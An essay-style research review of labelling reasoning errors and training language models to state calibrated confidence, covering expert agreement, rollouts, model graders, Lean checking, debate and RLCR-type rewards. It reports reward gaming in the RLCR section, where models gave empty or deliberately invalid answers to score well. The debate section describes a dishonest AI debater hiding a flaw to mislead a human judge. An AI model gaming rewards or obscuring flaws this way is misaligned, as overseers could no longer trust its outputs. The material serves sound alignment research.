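Experts can disagree about which step in a reasoning chain contains the error, whereas a single recalled fact has only one place for an error to be. This disagreement limits how well any probe can appear to perform. If two experts choose the same step in fewer than half of cases, a probe that always matched one of them would score below 50% against the other.

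Raw agreement can also mislead, because annotators who seldom mark anything as wrong will agree most of the time by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. For *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people labelled the kinds of error in failed attempts by AI agents. They agreed on 86.8% of labels, but kappa was only 0.47, which implies that chance alone would produce about 75% agreement. For *MedPRMBench* (2026), two physicians agreed on 84.7% of labels for 5,763 steps of medical reasoning. Kappa was higher, at 0.69, because chance agreement was only about 50%. That figure may still overstate how reliable the labels are, because both physicians reviewed error labels that a program had proposed and kept the ones they accepted, so they could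 both have overlooked the same mistake.

Raters can also agree well outside mathematics and medicine. In *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (2026), pairs of raters from a team of five law students labelled errors in 480 model answers about Vietnamese legal texts and reached a kappa of 0.72. This is evidence against a strong version of the third premise, since no program can check a legal argument. However, the raters chose from a list of nine kinds of error and could settle many disputes by consulting the legal texts, whereas there is no such text for the argument about adopting a neighbour's currency.

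Published benchmarks also tend to make the labels look cleaner than they are. For *LSR-Ben* (2026), three annotators marked the first wrong step in each solution, and the researchers discarded solutions that still had no majority after further checks, removing about 15% of the samples in all. These were probably among the hardest solutions to judge, where a good uncertainty signal would be most useful.

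Labelling reasoning also takes a lot of expert labour. For *Classroom Final Exam* (2026), 17 experts spent 945 hours screening, revising and checking material that yielded 449 questions with verified reasoning, or about 2.1 hours per question. At the $27.50 an hour that Mang and colleagues paid their annotators, that would be about $58 per question. A hard factual question can take hours to write and check too, but a program can then label any number of new answers at almost no cost. Step labels apply only to one trace, so if the model writes a different argument for the same conclusion, an expert has to start again.

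Finally, even a correct list of faulty steps doesn't show whether the argument fails. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced which steps a model's final answer depended on. In two reasoning models, QwQ and DeepSeek R1, more than 80% of the erroneous steps did not contribute to the final answer. Counting errors would greatly underrate such a trace, because most of the errors are in lines of thought the model dropped.

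### Estimating a step's value from rollouts

Rollouts replace expert labels with computed ones. The model repeatedly completes a trace from a given point, and the fraction of completions that succeed estimates the continuation value, often crudely.

If the true chance of success after a step is 0.1, the probability that eight rollouts all fail is 0.9 to the eighth power, or 43%. It is 66% with four rollouts and 19% with sixteen. A difficult but workable position will often score zero, the same as a hopeless one. Subhnil and colleagues note that estimates of zero are common when rollouts are few, and that the estimate can rise again later in the trace.

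This is one reason why Subhnil and colleagues looked at the best chance still to come, with a cut-off of 0.1. That rule protects against false zeros early in a trace, but it can also count a trace as recoverable when its true chance is always below the cut-off. One success in eight rollouts is enough, since it gives an estimate of 0.125. If the true chance is 5% at each of ten points, with eight rollouts at each, the probability that all 80 fail is under 2%, so the trace would almost certainly count as recoverable. Sixteen rollouts per point reduce this problem, because a single success then gives only 0.0625, and they used that many for some points.

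Small changes are even harder to detect. If a step lowers the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.4, measuring the difference with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 200 rollouts from just before the step and 200 from just after it. Most studies use far fewer, so their labels can reliably identify only steps that greatly change the chance of success.

The compute required still rises quickly. Labelling one twenty-step trace with eight rollouts per step takes 160 completions. Subhnil and colleagues used steps of at least 400 tokens, so a twenty-step trace has at least 8,000 tokens. If each rollout ends at about the same length as the original trace, it adds about half a trace on average, and the labels take about 600,000 tokens. Testing only every second step, as they mostly did, halves this.

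More rollouts reduce the random error but can't remove the bias from scoring them by their final answers. Suppose the model reaches the right answer in half of its rollouts, but a fifth of those successes depend on flawed reasoning. The chance of a sound solution is 0.4, but a million rollouts would still give an estimate of 0.5. Wang and colleagues raise the same worry about training data made this way. The method also needs an answer key, so it can't label the currency argument.

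### Models that grade reasoning

A second model can check a trace for errors, with or without an answer key. This is much cheaper than paying experts, but it can still be expensive. Mang and colleagues estimate that scoring ten solutions of twenty steps each, one step at a time, would take about 200 calls to a large model. Instead, they used one call per problem to write a marking scheme, then trained a small model to apply it.

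Graders have improved. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o was poor at identifying right answers with flawed reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better in Mang's study, where it caught 295 of the 304 solutions that human annotators had judged flawed, but it also rejected 93 of the 555 they had judged sound. The paper reports very few spurious accusations, but these 93 make up 24% of the solutions Gemini rejected.

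Models did worse on a harder test. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models, from the fairly weak Qwen3-32B to Fable 5, look for errors in the physics solutions. Without an answer key, their balanced accuracy averaged 0.637, where guessing would give 0.5. Gemini's balanced accuracy in Mang's study was 0.90. A small model's errors on competition problems are presumably easier to spot than leading models' errors on physics questions that are hard for everyone, and the two studies also counted different things as errors.

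When the graders saw the correct answer, their balanced accuracy rose to 0.796. The improvement came from traces with wrong answers, where the share of errors they caught rose by 30 percentage points. In traces with a right answer but a false step, the share they caught fell by 8 points, though the confidence interval included zero. There was no sign that seeing the answer helped the graders check the reasoning itself, even though the prompt had warned them that a correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

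Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the graders false keys. For 82 solutions with wrong answers, they changed the key to match the solution's wrong answer and told the graders it was correct. The share of solutions flagged as containing an error was 66 percentage points lower than with the true key and 39 points lower than with no key. For 50 sound solutions, the researchers supplied another model's wrong answer as the key. Flagging rose by 58 points, and in 83% of the newly flagged cases the grader located the supposed error at an intermediate step, finding fault with sound reasoning rather than just reporting that the answers didn't match.

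A model trained on grades from graders who see the answer key could learn mostly to predict whether its conclusion will match the key. Withholding the key avoids this bias but makes the graders much less accurate.

They can also make the same mistakes as the model they are checking. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) describes cases where a grader repeated flawed reasoning word for word and then approved it. Small models missed flawed proofs more often than frontier models did, by an average of 13.3 percentage points, while their false alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points. One stricter prompt brought the share of missed errors close to zero for most models. But a grader could do this by rejecting nearly everything, and the datasets didn't record where the errors were, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the graders had found real ones. Telling a model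 to look for flaws in its own reasoning, as Mei and colleagues did, also raises the question of whether the flaws it finds are real.

The choice of grader can also change a study's more detailed results. When *ReasoningFlow* replaced Gemini with a GPT model as the annotator, the share of errors that weren't used for any conclusion rose only from 89.3% to 89.7%. But the share that fed into a wrong answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%.

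In *AlphaDiana*, the model's labels agreed with those of the two human annotators at an average kappa of 0.54, compared with 0.47 between the humans. A model could therefore replace a second annotator on that task. However, its raw agreement was 91.5% with one annotator and 84.5% with the other, so its apparent accuracy could depend on which annotator is used as the reference. Matching human labels is also weak evidence that a label is correct when the humans agree this little with each other.

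### What a formal proof checker settles

In mathematics, a much more reliable label is sometimes available. People and models can write theorems and proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the assumptions and earlier results by fixed rules. No expert has to decide what counts as an error, and a proof can't pass by reaching a true conclusion through an invalid step. This label is better than most labels for facts, because it doesn't depend on an answer key that might be wrong.

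The checker doesn't check whether the formal statement is the one people care about. Suppose someone wants to prove a claim about every positive integer greater than 1 but accidentally writes "less than 1". No positive integer is less than 1, so any claim about all such numbers is true, and the checker will accept a trivial proof. Errors in definitions can be much harder to notice. If the formal definition of "smooth" is wrong, for example, a theorem about smooth functions may not apply to the functions people have in mind.

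Translation errors can cause a valid step to fail, too. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) translated steps of human-written reasoning into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about "all" and "some", and tested whether each step followed from the premises. In 21 of the 39 failed steps it examined, the person had made a reasoning error. The other 18 failed because of errors in the formal material, 11 in the translation and 7 in the dataset's own formal annotations. A bad translation can also make an invalid step pass, and reviewing only the failed steps doesn't show how often that happens.

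Formal checking can cover only part of a set of results, as with the new mathematics from an unreleased model that OpenAI released in October 2026. The collection contains 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation in which the company posed about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says it is sharing Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and will add more as it obtains them. It has acknowledged that results without a Lean version could contain errors. The independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

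For the results with a Lean proof, mathematicians still have to check that the formal statement and its definitions match the claim in the manuscript. This is far less work than refereeing the whole proof, and for a famous open problem they already know what the statement should be. The other results have no formal label, but that is not evidence of an error, because it may only mean that nobody has translated the argument into Lean yet.

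Lean also certifies only the formal proof, not the reasoning that led the model to it. A model could find a proof after many false steps, or write a manuscript with a gap that someone fills during the translation. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the families. Even if every manuscript had a Lean proof, researchers would have reliable labels for 722 finished arguments but not for the reasoning traces behind them. The manuscripts are also selected from the model's attempts, so the share with errors wouldn't show how often its reasoning fails in general.

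Formal checking therefore weakens the third premise considerably for mathematics, but only slightly for arguments in ordinary language. Wang and colleagues describe translating informal mathematics into formal languages as a significant challenge, and it is hard to see how one would begin to translate a claim such as "losing control of interest rates is too high a price".

### Arguments with no agreed answer

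Philosophical questions often have no agreed answer, so final-answer labels and rollouts can't be used for them. The other labels still work, because whether an argument justifies its conclusion doesn't depend on whether the conclusion is true. Two philosophers who disagree about free will can still agree that an argument uses a word in two senses or assumes its conclusion. They are less likely to agree on whether its premises are plausible or how much weight its considerations should get.

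The essay *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* takes a sceptical view, comparing philosophy with the hands that early image generators often drew with four or six fingers. Anyone could see that mistake, and developers could photograph more hands. But the essay argues that in philosophy, good training data is scarce, nobody can quickly produce more, there is no good explicit account of what makes philosophy good, and progress isn't easy to recognise. A reader adds in a comment that philosophers from different traditions may dismiss each other's best work as not even philosophy. If so, expert labels would partly reflect the annotator's own tradition.

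Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful in *Can AI do philosophy?*, arguing that people can generally recognise better philosophy than they can write. Philosophers could therefore grade AI systems that are slightly better at philosophy than they are, those systems could grade the next generation, and so on. The graders would assess the quality of the reasoning, not whether they agreed with its conclusion. The method depends on each generation being able to judge the next, and an early bias could pass to every later generation.

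The essay also describes a plan from the researcher Carl Shulman that avoids grading philosophy directly. Developers would train several highly capable systems with different habits of reasoning. One might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to simple theories. They would find out which habits do best in fields where answers can eventually be checked, such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then ask the systems with those habits philosophical questions.

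The plan assumes that good habits of reasoning in those fields are also good in philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that this may be false. Success in physics may depend mostly on finding simple theories that fit the data, while success in ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions, which success in physics would not reveal. Experiments on transfer give mixed and rather indirect evidence. A probe trained on trivia failed on word problems, but Zhang and colleagues' probe trained on logic puzzles worked fairly well on mathematics. Both probes were simple classifiers, and a general way of reasoning might transfer better.

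Researchers could test part of the assumption by selecting systems on their performance in mathematics and physics alone, then scoring them on forecasts once the outcomes are known. A good result would make the plan more credible, although philosophy would still be untested. The sceptical essay is right that the relevant skill lacks the quick feedback available for hands, but developers may still be able to select for some of it.

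Long arguments are also hard to label, even if everyone agrees on what a good step looks like. Barnes and Christiano (2020) called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. They were studying debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge who can't assess the whole question alone. Suppose a dishonest debater presents a 100-step argument with one flawed step. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the flaw, and any step the judge asks about is 99% likely to be fine. A procedure that labels steps one at a time would then approve an argument that everyone has reason to doubt.

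Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) reply in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* with a scheme in which one system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, gives each of these a probability. The prover then challenges one estimate as too high or too low, and the process repeats on that smaller claim until it reaches one simple enough for a human to judge. The estimator can doubt the conclusion without locating the flaw. If it gives each of the 100 steps a probability of 99%, the product is only about 37%. If the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, it can't reliably pick out a wrong estimate.

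The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win without much more computation than its opponent. One assumption is stability, which means roughly that small changes in the estimates for the smaller claims must not change the verdict on the main one. A chain of 100 essential steps is far from stable, because raising each estimate from 99% to 99.9% increases their product from 37% to 90%. An argument with several independent lines of support comes closer to being stable. The scheme also relies on people to judge the smallest claims correctly. In philosophy, people may disagree even about a claim that nobody can break down further, such as whether it is wrong to kill one person to save five.

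## Training models to track the uncertainty of their own reasoning

The usual reward for training reasoning models depends only on whether the final answer is right. It doesn't penalize unwarranted certainty, so the overconfidence of models trained this way doesn't show what training could achieve if the reward also depended on confidence. Since 2025, several research groups have changed the reward or the training examples. Their results test the premise that training has not closed the gap between how well models track the uncertainty of facts and how well they track that of their reasoning.

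Most of these groups still take their labels from an answer key. Their experiments can show that a model has learned to predict whether its answer is right, but they usually can't show that it has learned to judge the reasoning behind that answer.

### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models with a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, gives an answer, writes a short analysis of what could be wrong with it, and states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Its reward is

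reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. A right answer with a confidence of 1 earns 1, a right answer with a confidence of 0.5 earns 0.75, and a wrong answer with a confidence of 1 earns −1.

Suppose the model's answer has a 0.7 chance of being right. If the model states 0.7, it earns 0.91 when it is right and −0.49 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.49. If it states 1, the average is 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.40. For any chance *p* of being right, the average reward is

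*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

so the best confidence to state is *p* itself. An honest model then earns *p*² on average, which means it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

This reward favours giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, as well as calibration. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states a confidence of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated and earns an average of 0.49. It would earn 0.70 if it stated 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one.

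The reward for correctness is essential. When Damani and colleagues removed it, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which made it perfectly calibrated but never correct. Replacing the squared error with a logarithmic penalty carries a similar risk. If the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right, giving it with 30% confidence earns an average of −0.31, while giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. In a toy guessing task, a model trained with the logarithmic penalty gave an invalid answer nearly every time, but this collapse didn't occur on realistic factual questions.

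### One reward, two kinds of question

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5 7B in two separate runs. One used HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs containing the evidence, so the model had to learn to recognise when it lacked information. The other run used mathematics problems with numerical answers from the Big-Math collection. In each table cell, the first figure is for a model rewarded only for right answers and the second is for RLCR.

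| Test questions | HotpotQA training: AUROC | HotpotQA training: ECE | Mathematics training: AUROC | Mathematics training: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.50 → 0.69 | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.61 | 0.55 → 0.18 |
| TriviaQA | 0.50 → 0.73 | 0.38 → 0.06 | 0.50 → 0.67 | 0.43 → 0.10 |
| SimpleQA | 0.50 → 0.60 | 0.88 → 0.34 | 0.53 → 0.52 | 0.84 → 0.54 |
| Big-Math | Not tested | Not tested | 0.50 → 0.73 | 0.30 → 0.05 |
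| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 0.50 → 0.72 | 0.61 → 0.19 | 0.45 → 0.67 | 0.43 → 0.12 |
| GSM8K | 0.50 → 0.74 | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0.47 → 0.63 | 0.05 → 0.12 |

After the model was trained on HotpotQA, its confidence separated right from wrong answers about equally well on trivia, competition problems and word problems, even though it had never been trained to state its confidence about mathematics. It stated its confidence after working out an answer, unlike the trivia probe that failed on word problems.

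Calibration transferred less evenly. It was good on TriviaQA, mediocre on mathematics and worst on SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts that the model answered correctly only 12% of the time. On GSM8K, RLCR did not improve calibration in one run and worsened it in the other. The plain model in the second run was right on 91% of these problems, so it could get a low ECE by reporting near-certainty every time.

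The mathematics run allows an unusually close comparison because RLCR's accuracy was nearly the same on MATH-500 (60%) and TriviaQA (61%). Its AUROC was 0.67 on both. The model had trained on mathematics but not on trivia, which could mask a real disadvantage for reasoning. But in the HotpotQA run, the model had not trained on mathematics and still did as well on it as on trivia. Neither run suggests a large gap between how well the model tracks the uncertainty of its reasoning and that of facts.

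Another result does suggest a difficulty specific to mathematics. Damani and colleagues trained a second 7B model to judge finished solutions from the model trained with the plain reward. The second model's AUROC averaged 0.78 over three sets of mathematics problems, compared with 0.67 for the RLCR model's stated confidence. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model did slightly better, with 0.69 against 0.66. Written solutions to mathematics problems evidently contain information about their correctness that RLCR didn't teach the model to report.

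A small amount of extra training closed this gap. DeepSeek R1 wrote step-by-step checks of 500 solutions, and Qwen learned to imitate them before its reward training. Qwen's average AUROC on mathematics rose to 0.78. It reached 0.81 on MATH-500, compared with 0.72 on TriviaQA. Accuracy was about 56% on both.

The extra training also caused errors on questions outside mathematics, where the model often found the right answer while reasoning but then put an unrelated number in the answer space. Average accuracy on those questions fell from 51% to 44%, but adding a prompt instruction not to put arbitrary numbers in that space brought it back to 50%.

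### What the written analysis contributes

RLCR requires an analysis of uncertainty, but one example suggests that this analysis need not assess the argument, even if it appears to. Five friends watched 15, 19, 25, 21 and 11 films. All five saw 5 films together, three of them shared another 3, and the other two shared another 2. The model added the totals to get 91, then subtracted 20 for the films everyone had seen together. Its output stated that this subtraction had already accounted for the other shared films, and it answered 71. It should have subtracted another 8 for those films, giving 63.

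The model wrote that the approach was reasonable and discussed a possible ambiguity in the problem's wording, but it did not identify the false claim about the other shared films. Damani and colleagues describe RLCR's analyses in mathematics as generic, which is why they added the training on R1's checks.

Most of the gain comes from the reward rather than the analysis. When the researchers told the HotpotQA-trained model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. The model trained with the plain reward had an ECE of 0.37, and asking it for an analysis lowered this only to 0.34.

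The stated confidence reflected more than the difficulty of the question. It varied more across different solutions to one question than across repeated analyses of one solution. Weighting votes by confidence also gave higher accuracy than a plain majority vote. However, the model's confidences in incompatible answers to the same question should have added up to no more than 1. The totals came close to this limit on HotpotQA but exceeded it on unfamiliar datasets.

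RLCR can also discourage a model from tracking justification. Suppose a model remembers the answer to a problem, notices a gap in its derivation, and states a confidence of 0.5 because of the gap. If the answer is right, the model earns 0.75, but it would have earned 1 by ignoring the gap and stating a confidence of 1. Most flaws make a wrong answer more likely, so the reward usually favours noticing them, but not when a flawed argument reaches a correct answer.

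### Learning from right and wrong attempts

Developers can also teach self-assessment without reward training. In EpiCaR, the method of Yeom and colleagues, a model attempts each problem several times and learns to imitate its solutions that reach the right answer, as in ordinary self-training. It also trains on all its attempts, right and wrong, to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether the answer is correct. Its confidence is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". This method resembles P(True), but it trains the model on thousands of its own solutions.

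Yeom and colleagues trained and tested six models on the MATH dataset. Each cell gives the figures for the untrained model, ordinary self-training and EpiCaR, in that order.

| Model | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 0.53, 0.49, 0.57 | 0.84, 0.84, 0.87 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.56, 0.56, 0.57 | 0.38, 0.38, 0.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.54, 0.57, 0.60 | 0.50, 0.49, 0.42 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.41, 0.43, 0.64 | 0.10, 0.12, 0.30 |
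| Qwen3 4B | 0.68, 0.77, 0.84 | 0.09, 0.27, 0.14 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.73, 0.71, 0.80 | 0.20, 0.18, 0.13 |

EpiCaR had the best AUROC for every model, but calibration got worse for the smallest model in each family. For the 3B Llama model, ECE fell sharply while AUROC barely changed. That model solved only 9% of the problems, so it could have lowered its ECE just by learning to output "no" more often. Its Brier score was 0.097, worse than the 0.078 from predicting 9% every time.

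Ordinary self-training clearly raised ECE for only two of the six models and changed it by less than 0.02 for the other four. These figures also weaken one of the arguments for the premise about training, which is Yeom and colleagues' claim that overconfidence is a substantial drawback of self-training on successful solutions.

Yeom and colleagues report that EpiCaR also works on GSM8K and on programming problems. For the more capable models, a confidence-weighted vote among ten answers after EpiCaR training was as accurate as a majority vote among thirty answers after ordinary self-training. This is good evidence that the confidence estimates are useful for reasoning tasks. However, the labels still come from final answers, so a solution that reaches the right number through two errors that cancel out is labelled "yes".

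### Separate labels before and after reasoning

A single confidence score has to combine doubt about whether the model can solve the problem with doubt about whether a particular attempt succeeded. In CALIBER, Finlay and colleagues use a separate training target for each. If the model solves a problem in five of eight attempts, the target for its confidence before reasoning is 0.625 in every attempt. The target after reasoning is 1 for the five successful attempts and 0 for the other three. The reward adds one point for a correct answer and subtracts the squared error of each confidence.

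The confidence a model states before reasoning was hard to train. Its target is the same for every attempt at a problem, so if the model also states much the same confidence each time, the rewards barely differ, which leaves group relative policy optimisation with little training signal. In early experiments, the model settled on a few confidence values and never moved away from them. The researchers fixed this by training only the early confidence for the first 400 of 500 steps with a 7B model and the first 100 steps with a 30B model.

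Both models trained only on mathematics. Compared with a plain correctness reward, CALIBER cut the 7B model's ECE on Big-Math from 0.21 to 0.03 and raised its AUROC from 0.50 to 0.81, while accuracy fell by about a percentage point. The researchers used ECE and AUROC on the same mathematics problems to choose which version of the model to report, so these two figures are probably slightly too favorable. They didn't choose a version this way for the other datasets.

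A version of the 30B model that stated its confidence only before reasoning had an ECE of 0.023 on Big-Math, almost the same as CALIBER's 0.022, but its AUROC was 0.508. It had learned to state roughly its average accuracy every time.

Finlay and colleagues tested whether the choice of labels mattered by swapping them, so that the early confidence was trained on the individual attempt and the late confidence on the success rate. The swap made little difference on the 7B model's mathematics problems. On the three datasets outside mathematics, both models were better calibrated with the original labels.

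The confidence reported after reasoning does depend partly on the attempt. On those three datasets, the 7B model raised its confidence by an average of 5 percentage points after reasoning when its answer was right and lowered it by 3.6 when it was wrong. These changes are modest, so much of the final figure may still come from the model's estimate before reasoning.

### Facts and mathematics compared

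Three studies each tested a single trained model on both facts and mathematics. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on factual questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For each question, they sampled several answers from the model and measured how much their meanings varied. They used an answer key to convert this variation into a probability of error, then trained the model to state that probability for an answer it had already given. All answers to the same question therefore have the same training label.

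The table shows how AUROC changed with training. The starting point is a model trained with a plain correctness reward or, for Jenane and colleagues, an untrained model that reasons about its uncertainty. Where the studies report accuracy after training, it is in brackets.

| Method and training data | Factual questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR, HotpotQA | TriviaQA: 0.50 → 0.73 (61%) | MATH-500: 0.50 → 0.72 (45%) |
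| RLCR, mathematics | TriviaQA: 0.50 → 0.67 (61%) | MATH-500: 0.45 → 0.67 (60%) |
| RLCR with R1's checks, mathematics | TriviaQA: 0.50 → 0.72 (56%) | MATH-500: 0.45 → 0.81 (56%) |
| CALIBER 7B, mathematics | TriviaQA: 0.67 → 0.81 (63%) | Big-Math: 0.50 → 0.81 (78%) |
| CALIBER 30B, mathematics | TriviaQA: 0.51 → 0.86 (57%) | Big-Math: 0.53 → 0.80 (82%) |
| Jenane and colleagues, factual questions | TriviaQA and Natural Questions: 0.66 → 0.82 | GSM8K: 0.62 → 0.67 |

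Results were much better for facts than for mathematics only in the experiment by Jenane and colleagues. They were slightly better for facts with the larger CALIBER model, nearly equal in three of the other rows, and better for mathematics in one. If models had much more trouble learning to track the uncertainty of their reasoning than that of facts, the results should have favored facts more consistently, particularly when the mathematics was unfamiliar.

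The exception may instead have arisen because Jenane and colleagues trained only on facts. RLCR also trained on factual questions in its HotpotQA run and showed no such drop. But HotpotQA requires a model to combine passages and notice missing evidence, so it may prepare a model for mathematics better than trivia does. RLCR also retrained the whole model, while Jenane and colleagues trained a small adapter and kept the answers fixed.

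A model's calibration on new tasks may reveal little about how well it tracks uncertainty, as Jenane and colleagues' comparison of two labels shows. The model's ECE on GSM8K was 3% with their label, and 33% when they trained it on a squared-error reward with right-or-wrong labels. The AUROC was 0.67 in both cases, so the two versions ranked answers about equally well but differed in the probabilities they assigned.

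The size of the gains can also mislead. A starting AUROC of 0.50 mostly means that the plain model stated nearly the same confidence every time, not that it had no internal signal. The scores after training are more informative, but they have confounds of their own:

- A model that solves 82% of its mathematics problems and 57% of its trivia questions makes different kinds of mistakes on each, even if its tracking is equally good.
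- Five of the six experiments trained on mathematics or on questions that require combining evidence, and none used equal amounts of simple facts and reasoning.
- As with Orgad and colleagues' probes, wrong answers may be easier to spot in mathematics than in trivia.

The trivia answers also often came after some written reasoning, even though they didn't need it, so the comparison isn't between answers with and without a chain of thought. The table is evidence against a large gap in learning to predict correctness, but it doesn't compare confidence in a fact with confidence in an argument.

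### Marking doubt in the middle of an answer

When a model states its confidence only at the end, a reader can't tell which step to recheck. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained one model to state its confidence at the end and another to write an "uncertain" marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable.

Their reward for a final confidence of *q* is 2*q* − *q*² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. This is equivalent to the RLCR reward, and it worked well on factual questions here too. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. A model that always stated its average accuracy would have had a Brier score of about 0.23, so the trained model learned to separate right answers from wrong ones.

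The marker has a different reward. A right answer earns 5 without a marker and 3.5 with one. A wrong answer earns 0 with a marker and −2 without. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, and the marker doesn't change the answer, the average rewards are

without a marker: 7*p* − 2

with a marker: 3.5*p*

The marker is therefore worthwhile when *p* is below about 0.57. The reward depends only on whether the marker appears and whether the final answer is right, apart from a penalty for using the marker more than twice, so a model gets the same reward for marking the faulty step as for marking a sound step three sentences earlier.

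Guo and colleagues found that the first marker could appear anywhere in a response, and they take this as confirmation that the model flags doubt while still reasoning. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the marked steps are the faulty ones. Testing that would require labeling the steps and comparing the markers with the labels. We can't assume the markers would match, because Subhnil and colleagues' probes were no better at finding the failing step than a rule based on length.

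On six sets of factual questions, training raised the share of wrong answers that came with a marker from 38% to 59%. Accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, but this may be because the trained model wrote a final answer line in nearly all its responses, while the untrained model did so in only 59%. If responses without that line counted as wrong, the untrained model was right in about 30% of the responses that had one, slightly more than the trained model.

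Guo and colleagues also compared the models' hidden states before and after training. Training on final confidence left the hidden states almost unchanged at the point where the model states its confidence, but training on markers changed them increasingly in the later layers. They conclude that models mostly use an existing signal to state a final confidence, but must build something new to mark doubt midway. This fits the idea that a signal for individual steps is harder to learn. However, all of their questions were factual, and the two kinds of training also used different rewards and output formats.

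When a model is uncertain about a fact, either signal can trigger a document search. A system that searched only when the final confidence was low answered 41.6% of questions correctly, compared with 40.9% using the marker. It also searched on fewer questions, 48% instead of 61%. But a search won't correct a bad inference about whether a country should adopt its neighbour's currency.

### Preferring sound steps

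Step-wise preference training uses labels closer to local validity. In *Confidence-Aware Alignment Makes Reasoning LLMs More Reliable*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a second model judge each step of a mathematical solution. They counted the student model as confident in a step when its next-token probabilities had low entropy. If a step was right but the student was unsure of it, they trained the student to prefer that step over a likely alternative. If a step was wrong, they trained the student to prefer a correct one. They skipped steps that were right and that the student was confident in.

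On MATH-500, the method reduced the ECE of Qwen2.5-Math 7B from 0.184 to 0.081 and raised its accuracy from 64.8% to 76.6%. Ordinary preference training reached an ECE of 0.142 and an accuracy of 71.2%. More relevant here, entropy separated correct steps from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.86. After training, average entropy fell from 0.38 to 0.22 for correct steps and rose from 0.42 to 0.88 for incorrect ones.

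Taken at face value, this is the best result in any of these studies for a signal about individual steps. But the paper describes its labels inconsistently, which makes the result harder to rely on. In the description of the method, the second model checks each step, but in a later discussion it only verifies final answers. If it only verified final answers, the student would not have learned from step quality.

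The other problem is that the scores are strangely regular. Chen and colleagues also use entropy to abandon doubtful lines of reasoning while the model is answering, and they report results for three models on five benchmarks outside mathematics. All fifteen scores with this technique are within 0.1 points of 1.05 times the score without it. Separate experiments on such different tasks would hardly ever produce an improvement this uniform, so the paper's results need independent replication.

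Even perfect step labels wouldn't teach the student to notice an omission, such as the missing point about interest rates in the currency argument.

### Grading whole proofs

DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek released in November 2025, comes closest to training a model on whether its reasoning justifies its conclusion. Mathematicians graded proofs as complete and rigorous, sound overall with minor errors or omissions, or fatally flawed. DeepSeek trained a grading model on these judgements and added a check on whether the faults it named were real. The model that writes proofs also has to grade its own work, and part of its reward depends on how well its grade agrees with the grading model's. If its proof is flawed, it receives a higher reward for reporting the flaw than for grading the proof as complete.

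Asking for proofs of known theorems removes the confound in the other experiments. Every attempt has a true conclusion, so a model can't grade its proof well by predicting whether the conclusion is true. It has to use something about the proof or the difficulty of the theorem.

But the model learns to grade itself from the grading model, and only indirectly from the mathematicians. The two models could agree almost perfectly while both accepting the same gap in a proof. A good test would have experts grade several proofs of the same theorem without seeing the self-grades, then check whether the two sets of grades rank the proofs in the same order. Using a single theorem would ensure that differences in difficulty between theorems couldn't explain the agreement.
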